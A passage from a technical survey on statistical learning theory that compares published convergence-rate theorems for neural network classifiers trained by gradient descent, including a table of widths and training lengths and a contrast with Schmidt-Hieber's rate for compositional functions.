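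$$n^{-\min\left\{\frac{s}{2(2s+k)},\;\frac16\right\}} .$$

The total number of inputs does not appear in the exponent, so the rate can be reasonable even for long texts. A second theorem doubles the exponent if the posterior is close to 0 or 1 for most inputs. Its condition must hold for every $n$, so a fixed distribution can satisfy it only if no inputs have uncertain labels. Both theorems are about decisions, and neither gives a rate for the distance to the posterior.

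The table compares the theorems, with $\varepsilon$ as the target excess risk. The widths leave out constants and logarithms.

| Theorem | Cost | What it bounds | Width | Length of training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ji and colleagues | Cross-entropy | Distance to the posterior | $1/\varepsilon^{8}$ to $1/\varepsilon^{40/3}$ for noisy labels | About $R^2/\varepsilon$ steps |
| Hu and colleagues | Squared error | Distance to the posterior, error rate | Unspecified power of $n$ | Until the penalty has taken effect |
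| Petit and colleagues | Either | Population risk in the limit | Infinite | Infinite |
| Tsipory and colleagues | Squared error | Training cost | At least $n^2$ | Any time |
| Kohler | Squared error | Distance to the posterior | Above $n^{186}$ for $s=d=1$ | About the cube of the width |
| Kohler and Krzyżak | Cross-entropy | Error rate | Far more weights than examples | A set number of steps |

The statistical literature has much better rates, but many of them assume that someone has already found the network with the lowest training cost in a carefully limited family. Kohler describes one such result, by Schmidt-Hieber, for squared error. If the true function is built from simpler functions with smoothness $s$ and at most $k$ variables, the mean squared error falls as $n^{-2s/(2s+k)}$, up to logarithms. With 100 inputs, $s=1$ and $k=2$, halving the error takes four times as much data. Kohler's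 rate for gradient descent doesn't improve with this structure, and halving the error would take $2^{51}$ times as much data.

According to Kohler, it is an open problem whether a network trained by gradient descent can match Schmidt-Hieber's rate. Nobody knows how to find the lowest training cost in those limited families of networks. Gradient descent can find it in much wider networks, but Kohler cites a 2021 proof that such networks do not predict well on new data.
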